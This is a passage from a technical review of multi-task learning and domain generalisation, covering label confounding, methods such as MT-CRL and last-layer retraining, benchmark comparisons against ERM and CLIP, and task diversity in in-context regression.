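If the image shows both factors, ERM on task a alone would learn the same formula from unlimited data, so this calculation is not yet evidence against multi-task learning. The case against extra tasks also requires that training on task b makes F_b easier for task a's head to use, which needs to be tested experimentally.

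Hu and colleagues tested this on simulated factors like those above and on pairs of handwritten digits, with one task per digit. In both datasets, the relation between the labels changed from training to testing. To measure how much each model relied on the other task's factor, they divided the output's sensitivity to that factor by its total sensitivity to all factors.

| Data and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reliance on the other task's factor |
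|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, single-task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 13% |
| Simulated, multi-task | 93.6% | 88.2% | 25% |
| Digit pairs, single-task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26% |
| Digit pairs, multi-task | 98.7% | 84.6% | 33% |

Single-task models also used the wrong factor, but relied on it less. The multi-task models fitted the training data slightly better, so neither a lack of capacity nor poor optimisation explains their lower test accuracy. The gap in test accuracy grew from 2.3 points with three simulated tasks to 7.8 with eight.

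Irrelevant factors can do harm even when the labels are independent, because a head fitted to limited data gives these factors some weight by chance. If each of ten tasks needs its own five factors and the label noise has variance σ², then by the earlier parameter count, a head fitted to 200 labels has an error of about 0.25σ² when it uses all 50 features and 0.025σ² when it uses only the five its task needs.

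### The assumption that label confounding breaks

The recovery theorems for linear labels assume that the label noise is independent of the factors. Under this assumption, even strongly correlated labels do not introduce spurious features, given unlimited data. In Hu and colleagues' model, F_b still carries information about Y_a when F_a is known, so the assumption fails.

Confounding can also prevent linear recovery. In the example above, the log-odds for the two labels are

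2F_a + g(F_b) and 2F_b + g(F_a)

With 90% agreement, g levels off at about −2.2 and 2.2. If an encoder has two outputs and linear heads fit both tasks perfectly, its outputs must be linear combinations of these log-odds, which are nonlinear functions of the factors. The outputs still determine both factors, but not linearly, so linear identifiability fails. Linear identifiability holds again at m = 0.5, where g is zero.

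### Separate modules and a learned graph

Hu and colleagues propose Multi-Task Causal Representation Learning (MT-CRL), which replaces the single encoder with K modules, Φ₁ to Φ_K. The prediction for task t is

f_t(Σ_i A_ti Φ_i(x))

Here f_t is the head for task t, and A_ti, a number between 0 and 1, is the task's weight on module i. The weights form a graph that links tasks to modules. In the cow example, the cow task should have a weight near zero on any module that represents the background.

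Three additions to the training loss encourage this:

- A decorrelation penalty reduces the correlations between the outputs of different modules, so that each module represents something different.
- A graph penalty pushes the weights A_ti towards zero, while a balancing term rewards spreading the total weight evenly over the modules. The sharing penalty of Fumero and colleagues does the opposite, by concentrating weight on a few coordinates.
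- An invariance penalty compares environments. For each task, it measures how the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights A_ti varies between environments.

The gradient shows whether more weight on a module would reduce the loss. If more weight on the background module reduces the loss in one environment and increases it in another, the gradients differ and the penalty is high. The penalty adjusts the modules and the graph but leaves the heads fixed, because a flexible head could bring the gradient to zero without making the prediction invariant.

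The experiments used only two environments, the training set and the validation set. Because the penalty uses validation labels, Hu and colleagues added the validation data to the training sets of the competing methods. The table shows performance relative to plain multi-task training, averaged over the tasks in each dataset.

| Dataset | Tasks | What differs in the test set | Single-task | MT-CRL |
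|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | 2 | pairs of digits | +3.3% | +8.1% |
| MovieLens | 18 | dates of film ratings | about 0 | +1.1% |
| Taskonomy | 8 | buildings | −2.5% | +7.1% |
| Cityscapes | 2 | cities | −2.4% | +2.8% |
| NYUv2 | 3 | types of room | −12.2% | +8.2% |

MT-CRL gained 5.5% on average. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of the tasks' gradients, gained 3.5%, and MT-CRL without the invariance penalty gained 3.0%. The modules and the other penalties therefore account for roughly half of the improvement.

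Plain multi-task training was clearly worse than single-task training only on Multi-MNIST, where Hu and colleagues ensured that no digit pair from training appeared in the test set. On the photo datasets, sharing an encoder helped on average even without MT-CRL. These results show that confounding can outweigh the benefits of sharing, but not that it usually does.

### Predicting all the labels together

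*Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) addresses the same kind of shift without changing the training. The paper assumes that the labels cause the image, and that a hidden variable influences the labels but not the image directly. For example, people wear hats and scarves together in winter, but the season affects an indoor photograph only through their clothes.

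If the season changes, so does p(y, y′), the frequency of each combination of labels. The distribution of images for a given combination, p(x | y, y′), stays the same. Makino and colleagues therefore look for the combination that makes the image most probable. By Bayes' rule, this is the combination that maximises p(y, y′ | x) / p(y, y′), so nobody has to model the images. In practice, they choose y and y′ to maximise

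log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′)

An ordinary multi-task network provides the first two terms, and the third comes from counting label combinations in the training set. Setting α to 0 gives the usual predictions, and setting it to 1 removes the influence of the training frequencies as far as the approximation allows.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a hat and a 10% chance of showing a scarf. In the training data, 45% of people wore both, 45% wore neither, 5% wore only a hat, and 5% wore only a scarf.

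| Combination | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hat and scarf | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Hat only | 0.36 | 7.2 |
| Scarf only | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 1.2 |

The usual prediction is "neither". At α = 1 it becomes "hat only", because the network's low estimate for the hat partly reflects the absence of a scarf. In the earlier example with F_a and F_b, maximising the exact p(x | y, y′) gives the same answer as using F_a alone. Accuracy is then 84.1% at every level of agreement, but this gives up 4.7 points on data that resemble the training set.

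The formula multiplies separate predictions for the two labels, although the assumed model allows the labels to remain dependent once the image is known. Makino and colleagues tested a network that directly predicts the four combinations of two clothing labels and found a very similar pattern of results.

For the main experiments, they used photographs labelled with clothing and other attributes, and indoor scenes labelled with objects and scene types. They simulated shifts by reweighting the test examples. As the shifts became more severe, the best α and the gain increased for both datasets and all the network types they tried. One pair of tasks was an exception, because accuracy on it rose with their measure of severity.

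These results use the best α for each test distribution, which would not be known in advance. Further tests used the largest α that kept the loss of validation accuracy within a set limit. This improved accuracy under the most severe shifts by up to roughly 20%. However, reweighting leaves p(x | y, y′) unchanged, so the experiments satisfy the method's main assumption by construction.

The method is also hard to extend to many tasks. Twenty yes-or-no labels have more than a million combinations, most of which would never occur in a typical training set. Adding a small count to each combination avoids dividing by zero, but the estimated frequencies are still unreliable.

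### When the encoder is too small

Negative transfer can occur without any confounding or shift. Suppose the labels of three tasks are independent factors z₁, z₂ and z₃, with variances 1, 2 and 3. An encoder with two outputs can fit the first two tasks with zero error. If we add the third task, the encoder minimises total squared error by keeping z₂ and z₃, so the error on the first task rises from 0 to 1. The recovery theorem excludes this case because it assumes an encoder with at least d outputs and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

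Makino and colleagues report a case that fits this explanation. On the indoor scenes, two separate networks classified objects with 74.9% accuracy and scenes with 73.0%. One network with shared layers scored 71.0% and 71.9%, despite extensive tuning. A design that keeps both networks and mixes their features at every layer scored 75.0% and 73.7%. The shared network had about half as many parameters as the separate ones and may also have been harder to train, and the comparison does not distinguish these possible causes of its lower accuracy.

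Training can fail even when the encoder has enough capacity, because two tasks may require opposite changes to the same weights. Methods such as PCGrad adjust the conflicting gradients at each training step. Two methods from 2026 instead impose a structure on the representation.

### One direction per task

Huang, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Expansion*, reserve a separate direction in the representation for every task. At each training epoch, their method:

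1. computes the covariance matrix of the features;
2. takes as many of its leading eigenvectors as there are tasks and assigns one to each;
3. projects the features onto each eigenvector and computes each task's loss from its own projection.

The eigenvectors are orthogonal, so a change along one task's direction does not alter another task's projection. The method also matches new eigenvectors to those of the previous epoch, because a task's direction could otherwise change abruptly.

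Huang and colleagues tested five tasks on about 30,000 rendered images of objects. Three tasks were to predict viewing angles, and the other two were to predict the object's category and the identity of its 3D model. The table shows results for azimuth, the horizontal viewing angle, and for identity. The rank correlation measures how well the representation orders images by azimuth. Nash-MTL is a method for balancing gradients.

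| Method | Rank correlation, azimuth | Azimuth error (radians) | Identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of losses | 0.01 | 0.77 | 99% |
| Nash-MTL | 0.45 | 0.12 | 99% |
| Domain Expansion | 0.95 | 0.07 | 94% |

Always guessing the middle of the range would give an azimuth error of about 0.79, so the plain weighted sum had learned almost nothing about the angle. Domain Expansion organised the representation much better than Nash-MTL, but the difference in prediction error was smaller, and Domain Expansion's identity accuracy was lower. Huang and colleagues did not compare these results with single-task networks, so the table does not show how much of the interference the method removed. They also did not test on shifted data.

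Orthogonal directions are unlikely to solve label confounding, because projections onto eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are uncorrelated in the training data. If two labels have a correlation of 0.9, the average correlation between each of two uncorrelated coordinates and its label can be at most 0.85, the same limit as for ERM-ICA. The directions also separate only the final features, so the tasks' gradients can still conflict in the shared layers below.

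### Semantic and residual features

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, divide the representation into a semantic part, which should contain what the tasks need, and a residual part for everything else, such as texture and lighting. All heads read only the semantic part. Since this alone would not stop lighting from entering the semantic part, they add three terms to the training loss:

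- A reconstruction loss requires a decoder to rebuild the image from both parts. For scenes, the decoder computes surface directions from the semantic part, and colour and lighting from the residual part.
- An independence penalty reduces the linear dependence between the two parts.
- A counterfactual loss combines the semantic part of one image with the residual part of another, decodes the result and requires the network to predict the original labels from it.

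Their theoretical argument is that balancing gradients cannot make a model robust if the representation mixes semantic and residual factors. The proof considers a single feature,

cos ψ · Z_s + sin ψ · Z_r

where Z_s determines the label, Z_r is a nuisance and the angle ψ measures how strongly they are mixed. If ψ is 45 degrees, the label is Z_s plus noise, and both factors have variance 1, the best head has a weight of 0.71. When the variance of Z_r rises to 9, the mean squared error rises by 2.

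This lower bound depends on the head receiving only one mixed feature. Their theorem, however, assumes a rotation of both factors, which gives two features. An unregularised linear head can undo that rotation and recover Z_s exactly. The argument therefore applies when the encoder has lost information, but not when its output is an invertible mixture of all the factors.

Wu and colleagues compared CORE-MTL with ten other multi-task methods. The table shows how well CORE-MTL and plain multi-task training with equal task weights label image regions. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect.

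| Test | Equal weights | CORE-MTL |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, no deliberate shift | 0.532 | 0.569 |
| Cityscapes, no deliberate shift | 0.696 | 0.723 |
| Trained on computer-game streets, tested on real ones | 0.541 | 0.544 |
| Cityscapes with fog, blur, noise or altered contrast | 0.583 | 0.610 |
| Artificial class colours, permuted in the test | 0.336 | 0.374 |

CORE-MTL's gain of 0.003 in the test from game streets to real ones is too small to be convincing. In later tests with apparently the same settings, it scored 0.566 and 0.573, so its scores varied between runs by much more than the gain. Its best score on this test, 0.580, came without the independence penalty. Depth estimation gives better evidence, since CORE-MTL's error on real streets was 0.098, compared with 0.135 for equal weights.

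In the last experiment, each object class had a fixed colour in training and a different one in testing. CORE-MTL scored 0.830 with the training colours and 0.374 with the permuted ones, so it still relied heavily on colour.

CORE-MTL does not separate one task's causes from another's, because every head takes the whole semantic part as input. In the cow example, the landscape task depends on the background, so the background belongs in the semantic part and the cow head can still use it.

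### City tasks and new facts

In the experiments above, the harm appears in a trained network's predictions. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) describes harm that appears only when a multi-task network has to learn something new.

Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random number as its name, and the network never sees its coordinates. The seven tasks ask for:

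- the distance between two cities;
- the area of a triangle of cities;
- the angle between three cities;
- the compass direction from one city to another;
- the perimeter of a polygon of cities;
- whether a city lies inside a group of others;
- whether two line segments between cities cross.

Networks trained on different single tasks represented the cities very differently, and the distance task produced the most unusual representations. Training on two or three tasks made the representations much more alike, even between networks that had no task in common. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities like a world map. Networks failed to learn the crossing task alone but learned it when they trained on any other task with it.

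Park then added Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them. After fine-tuning on angles alone, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances alone, it could use them only for distances.

Combining the distance task with another did further damage. Park fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance tended to do worse. Park also trained a linear probe to read the original cities' coordinates from the network and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distances, so the network had stored the new cities outside its shared map.

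Park calls a task divergent if it produces unusual representations when a network trains on it alone. Only the distance task clearly fits this definition, so the evidence linking unusual representations to failed fine-tuning comes mainly from one task. Park describes this evidence as correlational and does not identify the mechanism.

These results are consistent with the recovery theorems, which assume that the input determines the factors. Here each city's input is a random number that contains no information about the city's position, so the network has to learn each position from the answers and can't work out a new city's position from what it learned about others. The theorems also assume the lowest possible loss on enough tasks for the inputs in question. Fine-tuning used only one or two tasks for Atlantis, and most of the answers are nonlinear in the coordinates.

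Distances to three known cities that do not lie on one line fix the position of a new city, so the distance task did not fail for lack of information. The network could answer distance questions without making the position available to its other tasks. When Park instead included Atlantis in pretraining on all seven tasks, the linear map located its cities as accurately as it located the other cities.

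## Measured differences from empirical risk minimisation on shifted data

Fumero and colleagues' method trains an encoder on many small tasks with sparsity and sharing penalties. Compared with ERM, it raised average accuracy by 1 to 9 points on five of six datasets whose test data differ from the training data. On the sixth, it lowered average accuracy by 1 point but raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 19 points. These gains are weak evidence for the recovery theorems, because the tasks contained no new labels and changing only the head can produce gains of similar size.

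### Six datasets

- PACS contains seven classes of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS combines four collections of photographs that share five classes.
- OfficeHome contains 65 classes of object in four styles, including clip art and product pictures.
- Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water.
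- Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours.
- CivilComments contains online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. Comments that mention groups such as women or Muslims also receive separate scores.

For the first three datasets, the model is trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, and the score is the average over the four choices of test domain. All scores are accuracies in per cent.

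| Dataset | ERM | Fumero and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.5 | 1.8 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.4 | 1.0 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 70.9 | 3.4 |
| Waterbirds | 81.3 | 90.5 | 9.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 74.1 | 3.8 |
| CivilComments, average | 92.2 | 91.2 | −1.0 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.5 | 75.5 | 19.0 |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain came from birds on the unusual background. Accuracy rose from 52% to 73% for landbirds on water and from 69% to 85% for waterbirds on land. The means of the four group scores are 78.0% and 88.3%. The averages in the table are higher, but the difference between the two methods is about the same.

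On CivilComments, the method from Fumero and colleagues reached 75.5% on its worst group without using group labels. Group DRO, which uses group labels in training to give more weight to groups with high loss, reached 69%.

The lead of Fumero and colleagues' method on the image datasets shrinks when the comparison includes 13 other methods for generalising to new domains. The best of these scored 86.3 on PACS and 68.7 on OfficeHome. On VLCS, three of the 13 beat the 78.4 of Fumero and colleagues' method. CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of the features across domains, scored highest at 78.8.

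### Tasks without new labels

Fumero and colleagues create each task by picking five of the dataset's classes at random, or all of them if there are five or fewer. They fit a head on 25 examples and use 15 others to update the encoder. There are 21 possible sets of five classes in PACS and more than 8 million in OfficeHome, but only one in VLCS. On VLCS and the two-class datasets, the tasks therefore differ only in which examples they contain.

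These tasks do not increase the number of independent weight vectors, which linear identifiability depends on. By the earlier count for classifiers, K classes supply at most K − 1 such vectors, one for each independent comparison between classes, and choosing a subset of classes does not create a new comparison. Waterbirds has two classes, so it supplies one weight vector however many tasks one draws from it, and the theorems cannot explain the gain there. Nobody knows the true factors of these datasets, so one also cannot check whether the encoder separated them.

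Fumero and colleagues offer another explanation for the results on the two-class datasets. Because each task is small, some tasks will lack the spurious correlation by chance, and the penalties will favour features that work in every task. This is doubtful for Waterbirds, because a random sample of 25 training images contains an average of 1.25 birds on the unusual background, and fewer than 1% of samples contain five or more. Nearly every task therefore keeps a strong correlation between bird and background.

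### Differences in how the heads are fitted

Before testing, Fumero and colleagues discard the training heads and fit a new one on examples from the training domains, with equal numbers from each class. They say they did the same for the ERM encoder. However, their ERM averages for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome are identical to those in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which tested networks with their original heads. The scores for individual domains also agree to within 0.1 points, except that the sketch and cartoon scores on PACS are swapped. The ERM scores for these three datasets were therefore probably copied, in which case the differences between the method and ERM include the effect of refitting the head.

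The few-shot experiments compare the encoders more cleanly, because both receive a new head fitted on the same few labelled examples from the new domain. Each cell gives the accuracy with the ERM encoder, then with the encoder of Fumero and colleagues.

| Labels per class | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5, 81.5 | 59.7, 68.2 | 56.4, 58.4 | 79.8, 88.4 |
| 5 | 87.1, 88.3 | 71.7, 74.5 | 75.7, 77.0 | 79.8, 87.6 |
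| 10 | 87.9, 90.4 | 74.0, 77.3 | 81.0, 82.0 | 84.2, 89.2 |

Their encoder was better in all 12 comparisons, and on VLCS, OfficeHome and Waterbirds its lead was largest with one label per class. This fits the theory that a good representation mainly reduces the number of labels a new head needs. However, the new heads used the same sparsity penalty as in training, which may favour an encoder trained for sparse heads. The PACS row for five labels may also contain an error, because three of the four domain scores behind the 88.3 are identical to the scores without any labels from the new domain.

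On OfficeHome, labels from the new domain mattered more than the choice of encoder. With ten of these labels per class, the ERM encoder scored 81.0, about 10 points more than the better encoder scored without any.

An experiment on Camelyon17 shows that the results are sensitive to the head. Fumero and colleagues kept their encoder fixed and added the sharing penalty when fitting the final head.

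| Final head | Validation, training hospitals | Validation, another hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sharing penalty | 93.2 | 89.9 | 74.1 |
| With sharing penalty | 90.4 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

The new head raised test accuracy by 11.4 points, three times the original gain over ERM. But it did worse on both validation sets, so anyone choosing a head by validation accuracy would have rejected it.

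Measuring the penalties' contribution requires training an encoder on the same random tasks without them. Fumero and colleagues made that comparison on synthetic images but not on the shifted datasets, so the real-data results do not show how much of the gain comes from sparsity and how much from training on small tasks.

### Retraining only the last layer

A method with no extra tasks reaches much higher accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ordinary ERM, discard its head and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. For Waterbirds, this means that landbirds and waterbirds each appear as often on water as on land. The new head is a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, so it can drop irrelevant features. The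 table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | words such as "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | mentions of groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

On Waterbirds, plain ERM in this table scores 74.9 on the worst group, higher than the 73.0 scored by the method of Fumero and colleagues. Both teams started from a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet photos, but their ERM baselines differ by 23 points on the worst group, which is more than the 21 points Fumero and colleagues gained over their own baseline.

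Last-layer retraining, however, needs group labels. Fumero and colleagues balance only the classes, which leaves the correlation between bird and background in place. They also score 75.5 on CivilComments with a smaller language model, compared with 70.1 for last-layer retraining. Training the head on balanced data therefore cannot explain all of their results.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether ERM encoders learn the features of the birds themselves. They trained networks on data with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on ordinary images and on images of birds against plain grey.

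| Training images with the usual background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on the unusual background could recognise birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. In these experiments, the encoder kept the stable features and the head gave too much weight to the background, although in theory an encoder trained on one task may discard features that aren't useful for that task.

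ImageNet training may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Each image had a simple digit in the top half and, in the bottom half, a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new head could classify the harder pictures almost as well as a network trained on those pictures alone. This failed only when the digit always agreed with the label and the harder pictures were photographs of cars and trucks.

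Retraining only the last layer does not correct every failure on shifted data. When texture and shape conflict, ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, choosing the shape in only 21% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

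The training objective also affects accuracy on shifted data. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network from scratch on Waterbirds with an objective that places the classes in orthogonal subspaces. The network correctly classified only 47% of birds on the unusual background and 11% of waterbirds on land. An objective that separates the classes can therefore still produce a representation based on the background rather than the bird.

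### Comparing a new head with a new encoder

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, measured how accurate a classifier using an ERM encoder can be on a new domain. They trained networks on the training domains, froze the encoders and fitted new linear heads on data that included examples from the test domain. They call this "cheating" because those examples would normally be unavailable, though they didn't use the test images to fit the heads.

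These heads were about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. They usually came close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the domains, though the gap was about 5 points on a few domains. The same procedure did not reliably work on encoders trained only on ImageNet, so ERM on the training domains had improved the features.

This leaves little for a better encoder to add when the new domain supplies many labels. The remaining problem is to find a good head without them. For this, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE), which has two parts:

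- It whitens the features separately in each domain, replacing x with Σ_e^(−1/2) x, where Σ_e is the covariance of the features in domain e. This removes differences between domains in the scale and correlation of the features.
- It requires the head to give all classes equal probability at each domain's average feature vector, so that a shift of the average does not favour any class.

The covariance of the new domain is unknown, so DARE uses the average adjustment from the training domains. The table compares DARE's gain over ERM, averaged over domains, with the gain Fumero and colleagues reported.

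| Dataset | DARE, new head only | Fumero and colleagues, new encoder and head |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| VLCS | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| OfficeHome | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Small differences between the two columns mean little because their ERM baselines differ. Still, on OfficeHome, a better head on unchanged ERM features produced nearly the same gain as the multi-task encoder.

### Why ERM is a hard baseline

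Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many published advantages over ERM disappeared once they trained ERM carefully. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets, gave each algorithm the same hyperparameter search, and repeated the study three times. Their ERM networks used a larger architecture than most earlier work and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

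| Dataset | Best earlier method | Careful ERM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| OfficeHome | 65.5 | 67.5 |

These improvements of 1.2 to 2.0 points are about as large as the differences between most competing methods. A method's settings are also hard to choose, because no validation set has the same distribution as the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings without using data from the test domain.

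ERM remains a strong baseline. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists it at 85.5 on PACS, ahead of Group DRO at 84.4 and IRM at 83.5.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training domains push ERM towards stable predictors. In their main example, one feature is a cause of the label and another is an effect of it. If the label noise has variance b and the noise in the effect has variance c, ERM gives the effect a weight of b/(b + c). With b set to 1, ERM came much closer to the true causal model when trained on thirty domains, in which c ran from 1 to 30, than on three domains, in which c ran from 1 to 3.

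ERM improved with thirty domains because the effect variable became noisier on average, so this experiment does not isolate the influence of the shift. When the domains are equally large, ERM on the pooled data depends only on the average of c, and it gives the effect variable a weight of 0.33 for the three domains and 0.06 for the thirty. The weight would also be 0.06 if c were 15.5 in all thirty domains, although the domains would then no longer differ in this noise.

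The same applies to the experiment on coloured digits, where shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in the first training domain and 90% in the test domain. The table shows test accuracy for two choices of the second training domain.

| Colour disagreement in the second domain | Average disagreement in training | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
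| 20% | 15% | 28.3 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 49.5 | 57.4 |

In the second row, colour is less reliable than shape on average, so minimising average error should favour shape. ERM's accuracy is still far below the 75% that an ideal shape classifier would reach. Zheng and Teng also state a bound, for any predictor, on the share of domains in which it fails. This cannot be correct, because some predictors fail in every domain.

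### Large pretrained encoders

Encoders trained on much larger datasets have since exceeded the 2023 scores. One of the most widely used is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. The CLIP scores below come from *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025).

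| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50, Fumero and colleagues | 87.5 | 78.4 | 70.9 |
| CLIP, no further training | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| CLIP, all weights trained with ERM | 93.7 | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| CLIP, small weight updates (LoRA) | 97.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

Switching the encoder to CLIP raised accuracy on PACS by more than 10 points without any training on PACS, while Fumero and colleagues' method raised it by 1.8 points. Further training with ERM lowered CLIP's accuracy on PACS and OfficeHome, but not on VLCS.

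A linear head trained with ERM on a frozen encoder is enough for very high scores on PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), such heads reached 98.6% on a large CLIP encoder and 96.1% on a large DINOv2 encoder, which was trained on unlabelled images. With a small DINOv2 encoder, the head scored 87.6%, about the same as the method of Fumero and colleagues.

These scores leave little room to measure improvements. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), a new method added 0.9 points to a strong CLIP baseline on PACS and 0.5 on VLCS. According to the paper, these benchmarks have too few classes and images to test such models properly.

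It is also unclear how new the test domains are to CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites evidence that CLIP may succeed because its pretraining data contains similar images, and reports that training all of CLIP's weights gave worse results than leaving them unchanged on the most unfamiliar datasets. Without further training, CLIP scored 33.4% on wildlife camera photographs, compared with 46.1% for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM.

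CLIP's captions are far more varied than the class labels of any benchmark, so its success fits the idea that diverse targets produce better features. But CLIP also uses much more training data and a different architecture, and these comparisons do not show how much each difference contributed.

### Labels that really differ

The closest test of the theory trains one encoder with different labels for the same images and compares it with single-task training. Hu and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments on negative transfer. Plain multi-task training beat single-task training on the photo datasets but not on pairs of digits. The gain on photos may come from generally better features rather than greater robustness to the shift.

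People who disagree about a text label it differently. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* compares several methods on sentences that 1,481 annotators rated from very negative to very positive. The test sentences came from a different source. D3G has a separate head for each annotator and combines the heads according to the profile of the person whose rating it predicts.

| Method | Sentiment accuracy |
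|---|---|
| ERM, one predictor for everyone | 49.1 |
| D3G, one head per annotator | 54.2 |
| ERM with the annotator's profile as an extra input | 90.5 |

D3G gained 5 points, but it also had access to the profiles, so the gain does not show that its separate heads improved the encoder. Giving the profile to a single predictor worked far better. On product reviews, where each reviewer had their own rating habits, D3G scored 71.8% and ERM 72.2%.

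Training on extra tasks does not reliably help, even without a shift. *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better* (2024) divides the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into 20 tasks, one for each broad category such as trees or reptiles. Separate networks for each task averaged 82.3% accuracy, while a single network trained on all tasks with equal weights averaged 81.5%. Equal weights improved accuracy on four of the five hardest tasks, including a gain of 6 points on aquatic animals, so most of the drops were on easier tasks. A method that adjusts each task's influence raised the average to 86.9%.

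*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies why the weights on auxiliary tasks matter, using a model in which the network can learn the target task exactly. In this model, auxiliary tasks change the path training takes towards the best solution but not the solution itself. The theory gives equations for the error on the target task, which can be used to calculate the best weight for an auxiliary task.

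## Task diversity in models that infer the task from examples

The recovery theorems assume a separate head for each task, so a new task needs a new head and labels to fit it. The small GPT-2 networks trained on yes-or-no tasks also had a fixed output for each task. In-context learning doesn't need separate heads. The model's input, called a prompt, contains some labelled examples of a task and one unlabelled example, and the model predicts the missing label without changing its weights. Language models do this when a user shows them a few translated sentences and asks them to translate another.

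### The standard experiment

Most controlled studies use linear regression. Each prompt has its own hidden vector w and contains pairs (x, y) with

y = w · x + noise

To predict y for the last x, the model has to work out the vector w from the earlier (x, y) pairs. In training, w comes from a limited set of vectors, while the test uses a w outside that set.

The vector w is a task's weight vector, as before, but x now contains the factors themselves instead of a scrambled version of them. These experiments therefore test whether the model can estimate an unfamiliar w, but not whether it could recover the factors from an image. The shift is also different, because the tasks change while the distribution of x stays the same.

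Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that the number of training tasks has a threshold. They drew M vectors from an eight-dimensional Gaussian, trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 pairs, and compared the predictions with two ideal methods:

- The memorising solution assumes that w is one of the M training vectors. It averages them, with weights proportional to exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is a vector's total squared error on the pairs in the prompt and σ² is the noise variance.
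- The generalising solution assumes only that w comes from the Gaussian. This is ridge regression, which estimates w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs in the prompt and y their labels.

Suppose the inputs have one dimension, the training vectors are 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. A new task has w = 0.5, and the prompt contains ten pairs with x = 1 and y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates w as 5/10.25, or 0.49. The memorising solution estimates it as 1, the nearer of the two training vectors, and more such examples would increase the probability it assigns to that vector.

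The memorising solution nevertheless has the lowest possible training loss, so a transformer can generalise to new tasks only if training stops short of that loss. With separate heads, by contrast, any model that reaches the lowest loss on enough independent tasks recovers the factors.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising solution, and with more tasks they moved towards ridge regression. Below the threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more prompts per task made their predictions more like the memorising solution, whereas above it more prompts made them more like ridge regression. Collecting more examples of the same tasks can therefore harm performance on new ones.

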